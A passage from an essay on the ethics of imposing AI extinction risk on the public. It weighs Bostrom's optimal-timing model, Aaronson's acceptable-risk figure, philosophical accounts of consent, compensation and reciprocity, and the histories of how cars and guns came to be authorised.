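*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

The best delay depends on the chance of extinction if people launched today (*p*), the rate at which research reduces it (*r*), and the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (*m*₀ and *m*₁). If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is eight months. If it starts at 50% and falls at the same rate, the best delay is 9.4 years. The best delay is shorter when progress is very fast, because the work is soon done, and when it is very slow, because waiting achieves little.

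These delays are short partly because of how Bostrom sets the death rate. He turns 40 remaining years into a constant yearly risk of 1 in 40, or 2.5%. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or 0.76% of the world's population. Most people alive today will die decades from now, so far fewer would die during a delay of a few years than the formula assumes. Putting 0.76% into the same formula lengthens the best delay from eight months to about 11 years in the first example, and from 9.4 years to about 20 in the second. These new delays are somewhat too long, since the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age, but using the lower rate still changes the practical advice a good deal.

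Bostrom's more elaborate models allow for impatience, better quality of life and dislike of risk. In many of them, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly, then pause for a few months or years before fully deploying it, while researchers test the actual system. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also lists ways a pause could backfire. Development might move to secretive military programmes or less careful countries, enforcement might require a repressive state, and a temporary ban might become permanent. He says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

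In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist, although his earlier work emphasised the loss of future generations. One critic points out in the comments on the paper that, by the same reasoning, every previous generation should have staked humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom answers that he was exploring one moral perspective among several, and that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on distant generations. That is true, but a government can neglect future generations and still regard the loss of all of them as a catastrophe.

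Even people who care only about those alive today might object to the arithmetic. Killing 97 people out of every 100 so that the other three could live 1,400 years would also raise average life expectancy slightly, and almost everyone would call it monstrous. Bostrom's calculation gives the same result for that plan as for a 97% chance of killing everyone, so a higher average alone doesn't justify gambling with other people's lives.

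The researcher Jan Kulveit objects that a count of healthy years leaves out most of what people want, such as happy lives for their children or a world that doesn't end. Bostrom considers concern for relatives but thinks it roughly cancels out, because some people want a delay for their grandchildren's sake and others want haste for their parents' sake.

It is an open question whether people would risk death from AI for a chance at a far longer life. The blogger Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, believes that most would accept some risk for a chance of immortality, since they already take risks every day for much smaller pleasures. He sees extinction as only a "shuffling up of deaths" that were coming anyway. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, expects that an ordinary person offered a life of 1,000 years wouldn't accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030.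 Neither cites a survey. Decker's comparison with everyday risks is weak because a person who goes skiing doesn't risk her children's lives by doing so.

### Aaronson's 2% and accumulated risk

According to Häggström, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction that a person would accept for the sake of advanced AI. The name refers to the scholar who sold his soul for knowledge. Aaronson sets his own at 2%, arguing that many other things could wipe humanity out and that AI might save us from them.

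Aaronson has also estimated the chance that AI will destroy humanity at 2%. In *On being wrong about AI* he jokes that he got this number by taking the geometric mean of the 50% that his most worried friends would consider sane and the 0.1% that his other friends might (√(0.5 × 0.001) ≈ 0.022). This estimate is separate from the Faust parameter, which is how much risk would be worth taking. A person could accept a 2% risk and still want AI stopped because she thinks the real risk is 20%.

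Häggström declines to state his own figure for acceptable risk, but he warns against applying any such limit to one model at a time. If a 2% risk is acceptable for GPT-5, a company could say the same of GPT-6, and its rivals could say it of all their models. If the risks are independent, the chance of surviving *n* releases is 0.98^*n*, which is 82% after ten releases and below 50% after 35.

The risks may not be independent. The 2% may reflect doubt about whether models of a certain kind are dangerous at all. If they are harmless, the thirty-fifth is as safe as the first, so further releases don't raise the total risk above 2%. But each new model can do things that earlier ones could not, so surviving the earlier ones is limited evidence that the next is safe. Keeping the total at 2% over 35 independent releases would require limiting each to a risk of about 1 in 1,700.

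Aaronson's limit, as Häggström describes it, applies to continued AI development as a whole, so it doesn't commit him to accepting a 2% risk repeatedly. But, as with marginal risk, each company decides only about its own releases, and none has to stop when the risk from the others' releases has already reached the limit.

### Who bears the risk and who gets the benefit

All these calculations add up gains and losses across a population. An economist may call a policy worthwhile if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers and still come out ahead, whether or not they pay. The total can therefore be favourable even if the people who bear the risk don't receive the benefit.

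In a rich country, the people who benefit from cars and the people endangered by them are largely the same. Most American adults drive, and even people who don't drive eat food that came by lorry. The overlap is far from complete, since roughly one American household in twelve has no car and its members are still exposed to traffic whenever they walk along a road. Most of the world's road deaths occur in poorer countries, where a man who walks to market beside a highway may bear much of the danger and gain little from faster travel.

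The objection applies more strongly to guns. About a third of American adults own one. The owner gets whatever protection and enjoyment the gun provides, while a neighbour bears part of the risk that the owner will misuse it or someone will steal it. The mismatch is reduced because most gun deaths are suicides, many of them by the owners themselves, and because burglars who can't tell which houses contain a gun may also leave unarmed households alone. Researchers dispute how much guns deter burglars in this way.

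Extinction caused by AI would kill everyone, but the benefits of AI could be very unequal. Jones points out that poor people should be more willing to gamble than rich ones, because extra income is worth more to them. In his first model with γ at 2, someone who consumes half the American average should accept AI even at a yearly extinction risk of 2%, while someone who consumes twice the average should refuse it even at 1%. This assumes that everyone's consumption grows at the same rate. A poor farmer whose income and health AI doesn't improve has no reason to accept any risk, however much the world gains.

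How much risk people should accept also depends on their age. Suppose a successful launch would add 20 healthy years to every life. By Bostrom's method, an 80-year-old with 9 years left should accept up to a 69% chance of immediate death, but a 20-year-old with 60 years left should accept no more than 25%. They can't choose different levels of risk, because there would be only one launch. Bostrom thinks giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, since the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain. But that depends on the new treatments reaching them, and he leaves aside whether the leading country or the developers would take a larger share.

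Governments could narrow the gap by taxing AI companies and sharing the proceeds, or by guaranteeing access to new medicines, so that the farmer gets some benefit in return for the risk. They would have to do this in advance, because nobody would survive an extinction to receive compensation, whereas a driver's insurer can pay the family of a pedestrian he has killed.

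## Imposing risk on people who have not agreed to it

A pedestrian may have a complaint about traffic because nobody asked her whether she accepted the risk, even if the benefits of traffic outweigh its dangers and an insurer would compensate her family for her death. The reply in the permissive argument is that the public has consented to AI as it did to cars and weapons. Whether that is true depends on what counts as consent and which of the people at risk have given it.

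### What counts as consent

Informed consent is agreement given freely by a person who understands the risk and could refuse. The idea comes from medicine. A surgeon must explain an operation, its dangers and the alternatives. The patient must be capable of deciding, understand the explanation, and agree to that particular operation without pressure. A patient who signs a form in a language she can't read has not given informed consent, and neither has a prisoner who expects a beating if he says no.

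People give express consent in words or with a signature. They give tacit consent through silence or conduct, as when a chairman asks whether anyone objects to finishing early and nobody speaks. Hypothetical consent is the consent a person would give if asked. A doctor relies on it when she operates on an unconscious crash victim.

It is easy to infer tacit consent where there is none. John Locke argued in 1689 that a man consents to a country's government merely by travelling on its highways. David Hume replied in 1748 that, by this reasoning, a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's authority by staying, although he could leave only by jumping into the sea. A. John Simmons later proposed that silence counts as consent only if people know it will count, have a fair chance to object, and can do so without serious consequences. Silence at a meeting where the chair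 has asked for objections can pass this test, but the passenger's silence fails it because he can't reject the captain's authority without risking his life.

Hypothetical consent depends heavily on what a theorist assumes about the people imagined to agree. John Rawls imagined people choosing the rules of a society without knowing which position in it they would occupy, and thought they would make the worst position as good as possible. John Harsanyi imagined people who knew they had an equal chance of being anyone, and concluded that they would choose the highest average wellbeing. Rawls's people might refuse any avoidable chance of extinction, while Harsanyi's would weigh it against the gains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) concludes that such thought experiments add little to our ability to judge real risks. Hypothetical consent also cannot replace asking people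 who are able to answer.

Here is how far seven people meet the conditions for consent:

| Person | Understands the risk? | Could avoid it? | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Roughly | Only if she has another way to travel | Tacit, for the risk to herself |
| Child passenger | No | No | A parent's, on the child's behalf |
| Pedestrian | Roughly | Only by keeping away from roads | None |
| Gun owner | Often | Yes | Fairly clear, for the risk to himself |
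| Gun owner's neighbour | May not know about the gun | Only by moving | None |
| Chatbot user | Some everyday risks | Everyday risks, but not a catastrophe | Everyday risks at most |
| Person who has never used AI | Varies | Not a catastrophe | None |

A parent can consent to the risks of car travel for a child because she is responsible for the child's interests and usually rides in the same car. AI developers do not have that relationship with other people's children.

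Green (2023), in *Should AI Require Societal Informed Consent?*, points out that the buyer of a self-driving car signs the company's consent forms, but the people the car might hit never see them.

### Whether using AI means consenting to it

Some people say the public has consented to AI by using it. ChatGPT had 100 million active users two months after its launch, and most of them chose to try it. The journalist Sigal Samuel rejected this argument in Vox in 2024, writing that much of the public doesn't know the true costs of these systems, and that many people use technologies they would rather avoid because they fear falling behind at work. She added that even a willing user of one AI system has not agreed to the larger project of building a general-purpose machine that outperforms humans.

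Her point about the larger project is the hardest to answer. The Prindle Institute writes in an article about AI assistants that consent has "a subject, scope and duration". For example, lending someone a car for an errand does not authorise every other journey.

The best reply is that people rarely understand everything they agree to. A driver who can't explain how her brakes work has still accepted some of the danger of driving. AI companies' warnings about catastrophe have been widely reported. A user who subscribes after hearing them helps pay for the next model, so it would be odd for her to complain that the company is building it.

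That reply shows that the subscriber is partly responsible for the risk, but not that she consented to it. Suppose her sister avoids AI altogether and has done nothing that could count as agreeing to the risk. If the next frontier model could kill everyone, the two women face the same danger. The subscriber has accepted the risks that come with her subscription, such as a wrong answer about her medication, and she can end them by cancelling. But cancelling would make almost no difference to her chance of dying in an AI catastrophe, so her decision to keep paying is weak evidence that she accepts that chance.

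### The taxi driver who asks

In Häggström's example, a taxi driver asks his three passengers before trying to jump an opening bridge, and they decline. The jump would save five minutes but carries a 1% risk of death, which is an average loss of 146 days of life for a passenger with 40 years left to live.

If only one passenger agreed, the driver still couldn't jump. A father can accept a risk for himself but not for his adult daughter in the next seat. Giving each of them a veto does little harm, because the driver can wait.

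Häggström doesn't think people need permission for every risk they impose on others. He wouldn't object to a manoeuvre with a one in 10³⁰ chance of a fatal accident, which is far less dangerous than crossing a street. Driving would be impossible if drivers had to ask permission for risks that small.

Häggström is right that Sam Altman, unlike the driver, has not asked for the consent of the people he may endanger. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* makes the same complaint about OpenAI and Anthropic.

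Häggström also counts the unknown odds and larger stakes against Altman, but these points are less one-sided. The chance of a catastrophe could be much higher than 1% or close to zero, though this uncertainty is a good reason to find out more before jumping. The possible benefit also matters, because a passenger who was bleeding to death might beg the driver to jump the canal if the hospital were on the other side. Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery, which puts everyone in that passenger's position, but a healthy passenger could still refuse.

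Waiting may also protect people less in OpenAI's case than in the taxi driver's, because OpenAI has competitors. If OpenAI waits, another company may take the risk with the same eight billion people, whereas no other driver will take the taxi's passengers over the gap. A rival's recklessness still doesn't give OpenAI permission to put those people at risk.

### Why medical consent does not scale

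Informed consent lets a patient refuse treatment that doctors recommend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes this as a veto that a single non-expert holds over experts. The veto works because an operation mainly affects the patient. Asveld (2006), in *Informed consent in fields of medical and technological practice*, names scale as one of the most prominent differences between medicine and technology.

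Suppose a company wants to build a chemical plant, and each nearby resident is 99.9% likely to agree, independently of the others. With 1,000 residents, the chance that they all agree is 37% (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). With 10,000, it is about 1 in 22,000. A resident who doesn't mind the plant could also threaten a veto to get a large payment.

The philosopher Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, warns that giving everyone a veto over risks imposed on them would create "a society of stalemates". His neighbour could forbid him to drive through town, and he could forbid her to heat her house with coal.

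Without the veto, however, the procedure is no longer informed consent. As Häggström reports, Hansson objects to using the term for an arrangement that "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". He also objects that a company often can't identify everyone its project will affect, and that seeking consent asks people to accept or reject a finished plan when they might have wanted a say in drawing it up. He thinks informed consent may still suit a company's dealings with individual customers and employees.

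In *Ethics in Engineering* (1983), Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger adapted the medical model by describing engineering as a social experiment. Engineers never know exactly how a new bridge or chemical will behave in use, so the public resembles the subjects of a medical trial. Martin and Schinzinger concluded that engineers owe these subjects information and a chance to refuse. When nobody can identify every subject, they would let a group with similar interests and exposure consent on the others' behalf. Their comparison is a good reason to monitor new technologies and tell people about the dangers, but group consent still keeps people in the experiment when they disagree with their representatives.

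The philosopher Jukka Varelius is more hopeful about collective consent. He argues that a veto can suit some group decisions and that informed consent need not include one in others. Consent without a veto is still called informed consent on this view, but it lacks the protection that matters most to someone who wants to refuse. Häggström considers geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the Earth's climate, perhaps the closest analogy to very advanced AI, because it too could affect virtually everyone. Pak-Hang Wong has examined explicit, implied and hypothetical consent to geoengineering.

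Häggström accepts that informed consent doesn't suit decisions on this scale. He still thinks AI companies need democratic consent, a form of public authorisation that can bind people who voted against it.

### Compensation and its limits

If society can't wait for everyone to agree, it needs another test of when one person may put others at risk. Comparing expected deaths is not enough. Hansson imagines a gas leak in a factory. If the managers send in the only qualified repairman, he has a 90% chance of dying. If they release the gas instead, each of 10,000 neighbours has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying, which makes ten expected deaths. Sending the repairman would lead to fewer expected deaths, but the managers might reasonably refuse to impose such a high risk on one man.

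In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asks why people shouldn't be free to harm each other as long as they pay full compensation, meaning enough to leave the victim no worse off. One of his answers is that such a payment lets the person who does the harm keep all the gain, whereas a victim who could have refused might have bargained for a share.

Nozick's other answer is that some acts cause widespread fear. If people could break a stranger's arm as long as they paid compensation, everyone would worry about it, but only the victims would receive compensation. He would therefore prohibit such acts. He is more willing to allow acts that cause little fear, with compensation for the victims, when it would be too difficult to find everyone and ask them in advance.

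Nozick also thinks that people who prohibit a risky activity may owe compensation to those the ban disadvantages. Someone with epilepsy who isn't allowed to drive loses an ordinary part of life, so the people the ban protects should compensate for that disadvantage. If a government stopped an AI company from training a frontier model, the company would have a weaker claim to compensation, because training such a model is not an ordinary part of anyone's life.

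Death is the hardest case for this account, because no payment can leave a dead pedestrian no worse off. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, classes it as a harm that nobody can compensate. The philosopher Madeleine Hayenhjelm argues in *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* that it is wrong to impose a risk of harm too severe for anyone to realistically repair.

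The threat of having to pay compensation would not deter a company from risking extinction, because nobody would be left to claim it. The company could instead pay people in advance for bearing the risk. Suppose the yearly chance of extinction were 1 in 7,100, which matches the world's rate of road deaths. At the American value of a statistical life, $14.2 million, the company would owe each person $2,000 a year. The total for everyone alive would be more than $16 trillion a year, far more than any AI company has. Even if a company could pay, people who were sent the money without agreeing to the exchange would not have consented to the risk.

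### Rights against risk

A man who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping neighbour wrongs him even if the chamber is empty. This suggests that people have a right against some risks as well as harm. But every driver puts the people nearby at some risk. If all such risks violated their rights, nobody could permissibly drive or light a fire. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis.

An obvious solution is to count a risk as violating rights only above a certain level, but Nozick doubted that a theory of rights could supply that level, because stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights. Hansson answers that a small chance of a grave harm need not count in the same way as a small harm, but he agrees that theories of rights give no principled place to draw the line.

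In "Imposing Risks", Judith Jarvis Thomson imagines turning on her stove and, through a freak accident, causing her neighbour's death. She holds that it was permissible to turn on the stove, although she ought not to have caused the death. Elsewhere she distinguishes infringing a right from violating it. Someone who infringes a right may have acted permissibly and still owe the victim something. This lets people get on with ordinary life while giving the unlucky victim a claim. The stove is also her hardest case, because critics deny that turning it on could have been permissible if doing so caused a death she ought not to have caused.

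In *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, Sune Holm argues that a threshold and a duty to compensate each run into serious practical problems. Without a good account of how much risk is too much, he thinks the problem of paralysis may be fatal to a right against risk imposition. Steigleder (2012) argues in *Risk and Rights* that a theory has to respect the rights of the people who act as well as those of the people they endanger. A pedestrian's right to safety therefore has to leave room for a driver's freedom to travel.

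### Judging each person's prospects in advance

Contractualism, which the philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed, judges an action by whether others could reasonably reject a principle that allowed it. It compares their objections one at a time. A million mild headaches, for instance, can't outweigh one person's death, because no one with a headache has an objection as strong as the dying person's.

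Johann Frick applies this idea to risk by judging how a policy affects each person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) explains Frick's view with an example of a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine would save them all but leave each child with one paralysed leg. Another would give each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death, so about 1,000 children would probably die.

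Suppose a healthy life is worth 10 and a life with one paralysed leg is worth 8. The risky vaccine is then worth 9.99 to each child (0.999 × 10), so a parent who cared only about her own child would choose it. Frick argues that a doctor could justify that choice to every family, including the bereaved, by saying it had been in their child's best interest.

Rüger objects to Frick's view with a case in which a villain has locked 26 hostages in glass boxes, one weaker than the rest. The villain will either shoot at the weak box, killing the person inside, or shoot at the 25 strong ones, disfiguring the people in them and reducing the value of each of their lives from 10 to 9.5. If everyone can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualism requires saving her. Suppose instead that the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in which. Each hostage's prospects are then slightly better if the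 villain shoots at the weak box (25/26 × 10 ≈ 9.62) than if he shoots at the others (about 9.52), so Frick's view allows the villain to kill whoever is in the weak box. Rüger sees no reason why making the boxes opaque should make that acceptable.

One objection to Frick's defence is that it seems to reward ignorance, because a company could strengthen its case by not finding out whom its product will kill. Frick partly answers this by appealing to people's prospects only after reasonable efforts to learn more, so a company that skipped an affordable test couldn't use his defence.

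Endörfer's objection concerns compensation. He describes Jeb, an Amish farmer who gets no benefit from air travel but lives under a flight path. Jeb is one of ten million such people, each with a one in a million lifetime chance of serious injury from falling aircraft parts, and he loses an arm. Airlines could have promised $500,000 to anyone they injured, or given each of them only 50 cents in advance. Both schemes have the same expected value, so a theory based only on prospects gives no reason to prefer the promise. Endörfer thinks it would be callous to tell Jeb after his injury that he has already had his 50 cents.

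Endörfer would judge a policy by the harm it will foreseeably do, even if nobody yet knows who will suffer it. On this view, airlines could fly if they fully compensated people like Jeb who are harmed by falling debris. But the view is very demanding if the debris will kill someone. He would still let ambulances break traffic rules, because they save more lives than they take. He suggests that perhaps airlines should keep flight paths away from homes and governments shouldn't set speed limits that are almost certain to cost lives.

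Other philosophers have sought a middle position. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, counts both the harm people suffer and the risks they have to live with. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* distinguishes real chance from ignorance and allows only real chance to weaken a person's complaint. On that view, covering the glass boxes does not weaken anyone's complaint, because it is already settled who is in the weak box.

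### Reciprocity

The American legal scholar George Fletcher proposed in 1972 that people have no special complaint about risks they impose on each other equally. Two pilots flying near each other create similar dangers, so a careful pilot owes the other nothing if they collide. The owner of a house below them endangers neither, so he should get compensation if a plane lands on his roof, however careful the pilot was. Fletcher was explaining who should pay after an accident, and his principle doesn't determine whether to allow flying.

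Hansson uses reciprocity to decide whether a risk is permissible at all. He starts from a right not to be put at risk by others, and looks for a rule for when society may override it. If greater total benefits were enough, a factory could endanger its neighbours for the sake of distant customers. But if every risk had to benefit the person exposed to it, Hansson could stop strangers from driving in Stockholm, since their journeys don't benefit him.

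Hansson's solution is an exchange of risks. Drivers, for example, accept the danger from one another's cars. The risks don't have to be of the same kind. A woman might live beside a factory whose product she never buys, while people elsewhere live beside the factory that makes something she uses. Hansson therefore allows a risk to be imposed on someone if it is part of a social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage.

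Even this rule would permit a society in which one class does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society. So Hansson adds that the system has to be equitable and give each person a fair share of its advantages.

Hansson's proposal is hard to apply to people like Jeb, who want no part in the exchange. A defender could say that Jeb benefits from the wider system, perhaps through hospitals and fire engines. But a defender who counts every benefit of that system could excuse almost any single risk. An AI company might claim that electricity and vaccines, which it didn't provide, make up for the danger of its model. Hansson calls his rule preliminary and doesn't say how to measure a fair share.

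### Cars, guns and frontier AI under each account

The accounts disagree most about frontier AI:

| Account | Cars | Guns | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation | Allowed for injuries, but deaths remain a problem | Same, if owners can pay | Not justified if it could kill everyone |
| Rights above a threshold | Careful driving allowed | Depends on the owner and the neighbourhood | Depends on the size of the risk |
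| Prospects in advance | Allowed | Allowed for owners in serious danger | Might be allowed even at high risk |
| Foreseeable harm | Only if a ban would cost as many lives | Same | Unclear |
| Reciprocity | Fair among drivers, less so for pedestrians | Doubtful for unarmed neighbours | Unfair without shared benefits |

Cars come closest to satisfying reciprocity. Two people who both drive to work impose similar risks on each other and get similar benefits. A pedestrian poses much less danger to a driver than she poses to him, but the exchange may still be worth it to him if he drives on other days. A blind man who walks everywhere benefits less, so drivers owe him more protection, such as lower speeds and safe crossings.

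A neighbour who doesn't want a gun gains nothing from permission to buy one, although gun owners could claim that the arrangement is reciprocal because most American adults may legally own a gun. If she buys one for protection, she also adds to the danger for everyone else. The arrangement would be fair to her only if other people's guns made her safer on balance, and researchers dispute whether they do.

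Judging each person's prospects in advance can lead to a more permissive answer. Suppose a woman's violent former husband is threatening her. A gun cuts her yearly risk of death by 1 in 2,000 but raises the risk to each of 1,000 neighbours by 1 in a million. The gun can be expected to cause twice as many deaths as it prevents. But her objection to a ban is stronger than any one neighbour's objection to the gun, so Frick's view would let her keep it.

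The same reasoning could permit the release of an AI model with a 10% chance of killing everyone immediately. A healthy 20-year-old woman with 60 years left would lose an average of six years. Suppose a dying patient has one year left, and the model has a 50% chance of giving him another 20 if it doesn't kill everyone. Releasing it would raise his life expectancy from 1 year to 9.9 (0.9 × 11), so he would lose 8.9 years from a ban, more than she would lose from a release. Contractualism is meant to protect individuals, but because it doesn't let billions of people like her add their objections together, one patient's interests could outweigh an enormous expected loss of life.

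But even under Frick's approach, a company could not take that risk carelessly. Yunmeng Cai, whom Endörfer quotes, argues that people may reject a risk if a safer method would bring a similar benefit. If a few more months of testing would greatly reduce the chance of catastrophe with little harm to patients, the company could not justify an immediate release to the 20-year-old.

Endörfer's view has the opposite difficulty. Cars are certain to kill somebody, so his view permits driving only if it saves at least as many lives as it takes. Its answer on AI depends on what makes a harm foreseeable. He says a harm is foreseeable if each of *n* people faces a risk of roughly 1/*n*, and also if it is nearly certain that at least one person will suffer it. The two tests give much the same answer for road deaths. But if AI had a 10% chance of killing everyone and otherwise killed nobody, the harm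 would meet the first test, because each person's risk would be far above 1 in 8.2 billion. It would not meet the second, because there would be a 90% chance that nobody died. Under the second test, his view could be stricter about an airline sure to kill one farmer than about a company that might kill everyone.

The clearest reason to treat frontier AI differently from cars is that the risk isn't reciprocal. Drivers impose risk on one another, whereas a handful of AI companies impose it on everyone. Most people couldn't build a frontier model, and a right to build one wouldn't compensate them, since each additional model might increase the danger. AI developers can reply that they and their children would also die in an extinction. Sharing the risk makes them less like a factory owner who lives far from the pollution he causes, but it doesn't give anyone else a say or a share of the profits.

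Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) distinguish three roles people can have in relation to an AI system: deciding about a risk, benefiting from it, and being exposed to it. A person driving alone on an errand has all three. An AI executive does too, but someone who has never used AI may only be exposed. Douglas and colleagues warn that people who depend on decisions in which they have no say risk being dominated by those who make them. This complaint would apply even if the executive made a good choice and nobody came to harm.

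AI could still meet Hansson's condition if the risk were small enough and the benefits shared widely enough that each person would be better off. An AI company would have to show this for people who never use its products as well as for its customers.

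## How cars and weapons were authorised

If asking everyone for consent is impractical, the permissive argument works only if cars and weapons had at least public authorisation, for example from a legislature or a referendum. The alternative is habituation, where people get used to a risk they were never asked to decide about. To tell the two apart, we need to know who decided, whom they asked, and whether anyone could have said no.

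### The canton that refused cars

Graubünden, a large and thinly populated canton in the Swiss Alps, came closest to a real public decision about cars. On 17 August 1900 its government banned them from every road without holding a vote, because they had endangered mail coaches and it feared a disaster. In 1907 voters rejected the cantonal parliament's plan to open some roads to cars for a 50-franc fee. In 1911 they passed a stricter ban that took away the government's power to grant exceptions.

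They had practical reasons, as Landwehr (2024) explains in *Graubünden*. Local communities had to do most of the maintenance on the gravel roads, which suited carriages better than cars. The first motorists were wealthy visitors, whose cars covered other people in dust. According to Steiner (2025), in *Graubünden's hairpin turn from car-free to four-wheel drive*, carriage drivers feared that their horses would bolt on the mountain passes, and the canton had recently spent heavily on a railway.

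In March 1920 voters rejected even a limited opening to cars, by 14,644 to 6,754. A group of residents then asked Switzerland's Federal Court to overturn the ban, arguing that no other canton still banned cars completely. The court refused in its *Urteil vom 1. Oktober 1920* (1920). It held that the canton needed only serious public-interest reasons for the ban, such as the danger to pedestrians, and that it was not for judges to weigh those reasons against the benefits of cars.

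Opinion shifted once people had seen what motor vehicles could do for them. Horses were scarce during the First World War, so the government let a few lorries carry food and fuel. In 1919 the federal post office, which the ban did not cover, started a bus service that cut nearly three hours from one journey. In June 1923 voters agreed to open some roads on trial. The trial law expired at the end of 1924 and the full ban returned, according to Zwischengas, a Swiss magazine about classic cars. Swissinfo's *The Swiss canton where cars had to be pulled by horses* reports that 52% voted to lift the ban for good on 21 June 1925. Historians and journalists differ on how many separate votes were held in total, with counts ranging from seven to ten.

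The process had serious flaws. Women couldn't vote on cantonal matters until 1972, though they used the same roads. Some people suspected that the government held the vote in June because farmers, who mostly disliked cars, would be away in the high pastures with their cattle. But the men of Graubünden could vote to keep cars out, and they did so for years.

Graubünden could refuse cars with little disruption because, as Zwischengas' *Das Jahrhundert des Automobils* points out, they had no place yet in most people's daily lives. Only 136 passenger cars were registered in the canton at the end of 1925, compared with about 126,000 now. A ban today would threaten most people's way of getting to work. The canton could also ban cars without its neighbours doing the same, because cars kept outside its borders didn't endanger anyone within them.

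### American streets

Most Americans never voted on whether to allow cars. In the 1910s they still regarded city streets as public spaces where anyone could walk and children could play, according to the historian Peter Norton. Judges usually agreed. One ruled in 1913 that "the streets of Chicago belong to the city, not to the automobilists" (Norton 2007, *Street Rivals*). By 1923 motor vehicles were killing nearly 18,000 Americans a year. About three-quarters of the dead were pedestrians, and half of the pedestrians killed in cities were children under 16, according to 99% Invisible's *The Modern Moloch*.

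That year 42,000 people in Cincinnati, more than a tenth of the population, signed petitions for a law requiring every car to have a governor that would shut off the engine at 25 miles an hour. According to Cincinnati Magazine's *How Automobiles Chased Cincinnati’s Pedestrians Onto the Sidewalks*, the law's opponents raised $7,365.50 from 2,200 donors, while one businessman paid for the supporters' entire $1,392.66 campaign. Opponents warned in full-page advertisements that the law would build a wall around the city, since visitors couldn't drive in without a governor. They also noted that a driver could put the car in neutral and coast downhill at any speed. The proposal lost by 92,427 votes to 14,012.

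Money alone probably doesn't explain such a heavy defeat. The local medical academy and the main labour council joined the Chamber of Commerce in opposing the law, and the objection about coasting was sound. The law received only a third as many votes in favour as the petitions had signatures, so the signatures didn't reliably show what people wanted once they had heard both sides. Cincinnati's voters did authorise driving faster than 25 miles an hour, but nobody had asked them whether to have cars at all, and the children who were dying in the streets couldn't vote.

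Norton thinks the episode taught the car industry that it had to change people's idea of what a street was for. The word "jaywalker" was already available to it. A "jay" was a country bumpkin, so a jaywalker was someone too backward to know how to walk in a city. In Syracuse in 1913, a man in a Santa suit had shouted the word at careless pedestrians through a megaphone. Boy Scouts in Grand Rapids gave out cards in 1921 telling people they were jaywalking, and in a New York safety parade a slow-moving Model T repeatedly hit a clown. A Michigan couple resisted by crossing everywhere except at the crosswalks, and collected about 15 cards. By 1930 most people accepted, willingly or not, that streets were mainly for cars.

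Norton's *When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders* concludes that this change was not "the choice of a democratic majority". Other historians, such as Scott Bottles, have argued that the public chose the car because it preferred driving to crowded streetcars. Millions of Americans did buy cars, and the Cincinnati vote suggests that many didn't want anyone to slow them down. But buying a car wasn't a vote on whether pedestrians should lose free use of the street, and people who didn't buy one lost it too. The public also had no vote on whether Boy Scouts should hand out cards to pedestrians.

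### The safety law of 1966

Congress didn't require national safety standards for all new cars until 1966. Until then, carmakers alone decided what the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader called "the margins of casualties in crashes" in *NHTSA's Past and Potential* (2006). By 1966 the country had 95.7 million motor vehicles, more than six times as many as in 1923. The yearly figures in the US Census Bureau's *Transportation Indicators for Motor Vehicles and Airlines* (2003) add up to about 1.4 million road deaths from 1924 to 1965.

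In *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), Nader accused carmakers of putting style before safety, and public anger grew. The carmakers at first resisted a new law and blamed drivers and bad roads. President Lyndon Johnson proposed allowing, but not requiring, the government to set standards. Congress went further and made the standards compulsory, and the bills passed 76–0 in the Senate and 371–0 in the House, according to the University of Delaware Library.

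"We have tolerated a raging epidemic of highway death", Johnson said when he signed the law, according to the LBJ Library's *Remarks at the Signing of the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety* (1966). After forty years of mass motoring, Americans still lacked the basic facts they needed to judge it, and Johnson admitted that the country didn't know whether faulty brakes, soft road edges or drunk drivers caused more accidents.

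The 1966 law was a clear case of public authorisation, and the rules it led to have saved a great many lives. But Congress was deciding only how safe cars had to be. No politician could seriously have proposed banning them, because there were already two passenger cars for every five Americans, and developers had built whole suburbs that people could hardly live in without a car.

### Guns in the United States

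The US Constitution prevents an ordinary majority from passing some gun restrictions. The Second Amendment, ratified in 1791, protects a right to "keep and bear arms". In 2008 the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that this includes an individual's right to keep a handgun at home for self-defence, and it struck down a handgun ban in Washington, D.C. In 2022 it extended the right to carrying a gun in public, and said that any restriction must fit the country's historical tradition of gun regulation. But in 2024 it upheld a law that disarms people under domestic-violence restraining orders.

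No living American voted for the Second Amendment, and repealing it would take two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. But a new vote would probably keep some version of it. *Gun Policy* (Newport, Neman and Fufunan, 2026) reports that Americans favour treating gun ownership as a constitutional right but also want stricter gun laws. Gallup has found that they oppose banning handguns for ordinary citizens.

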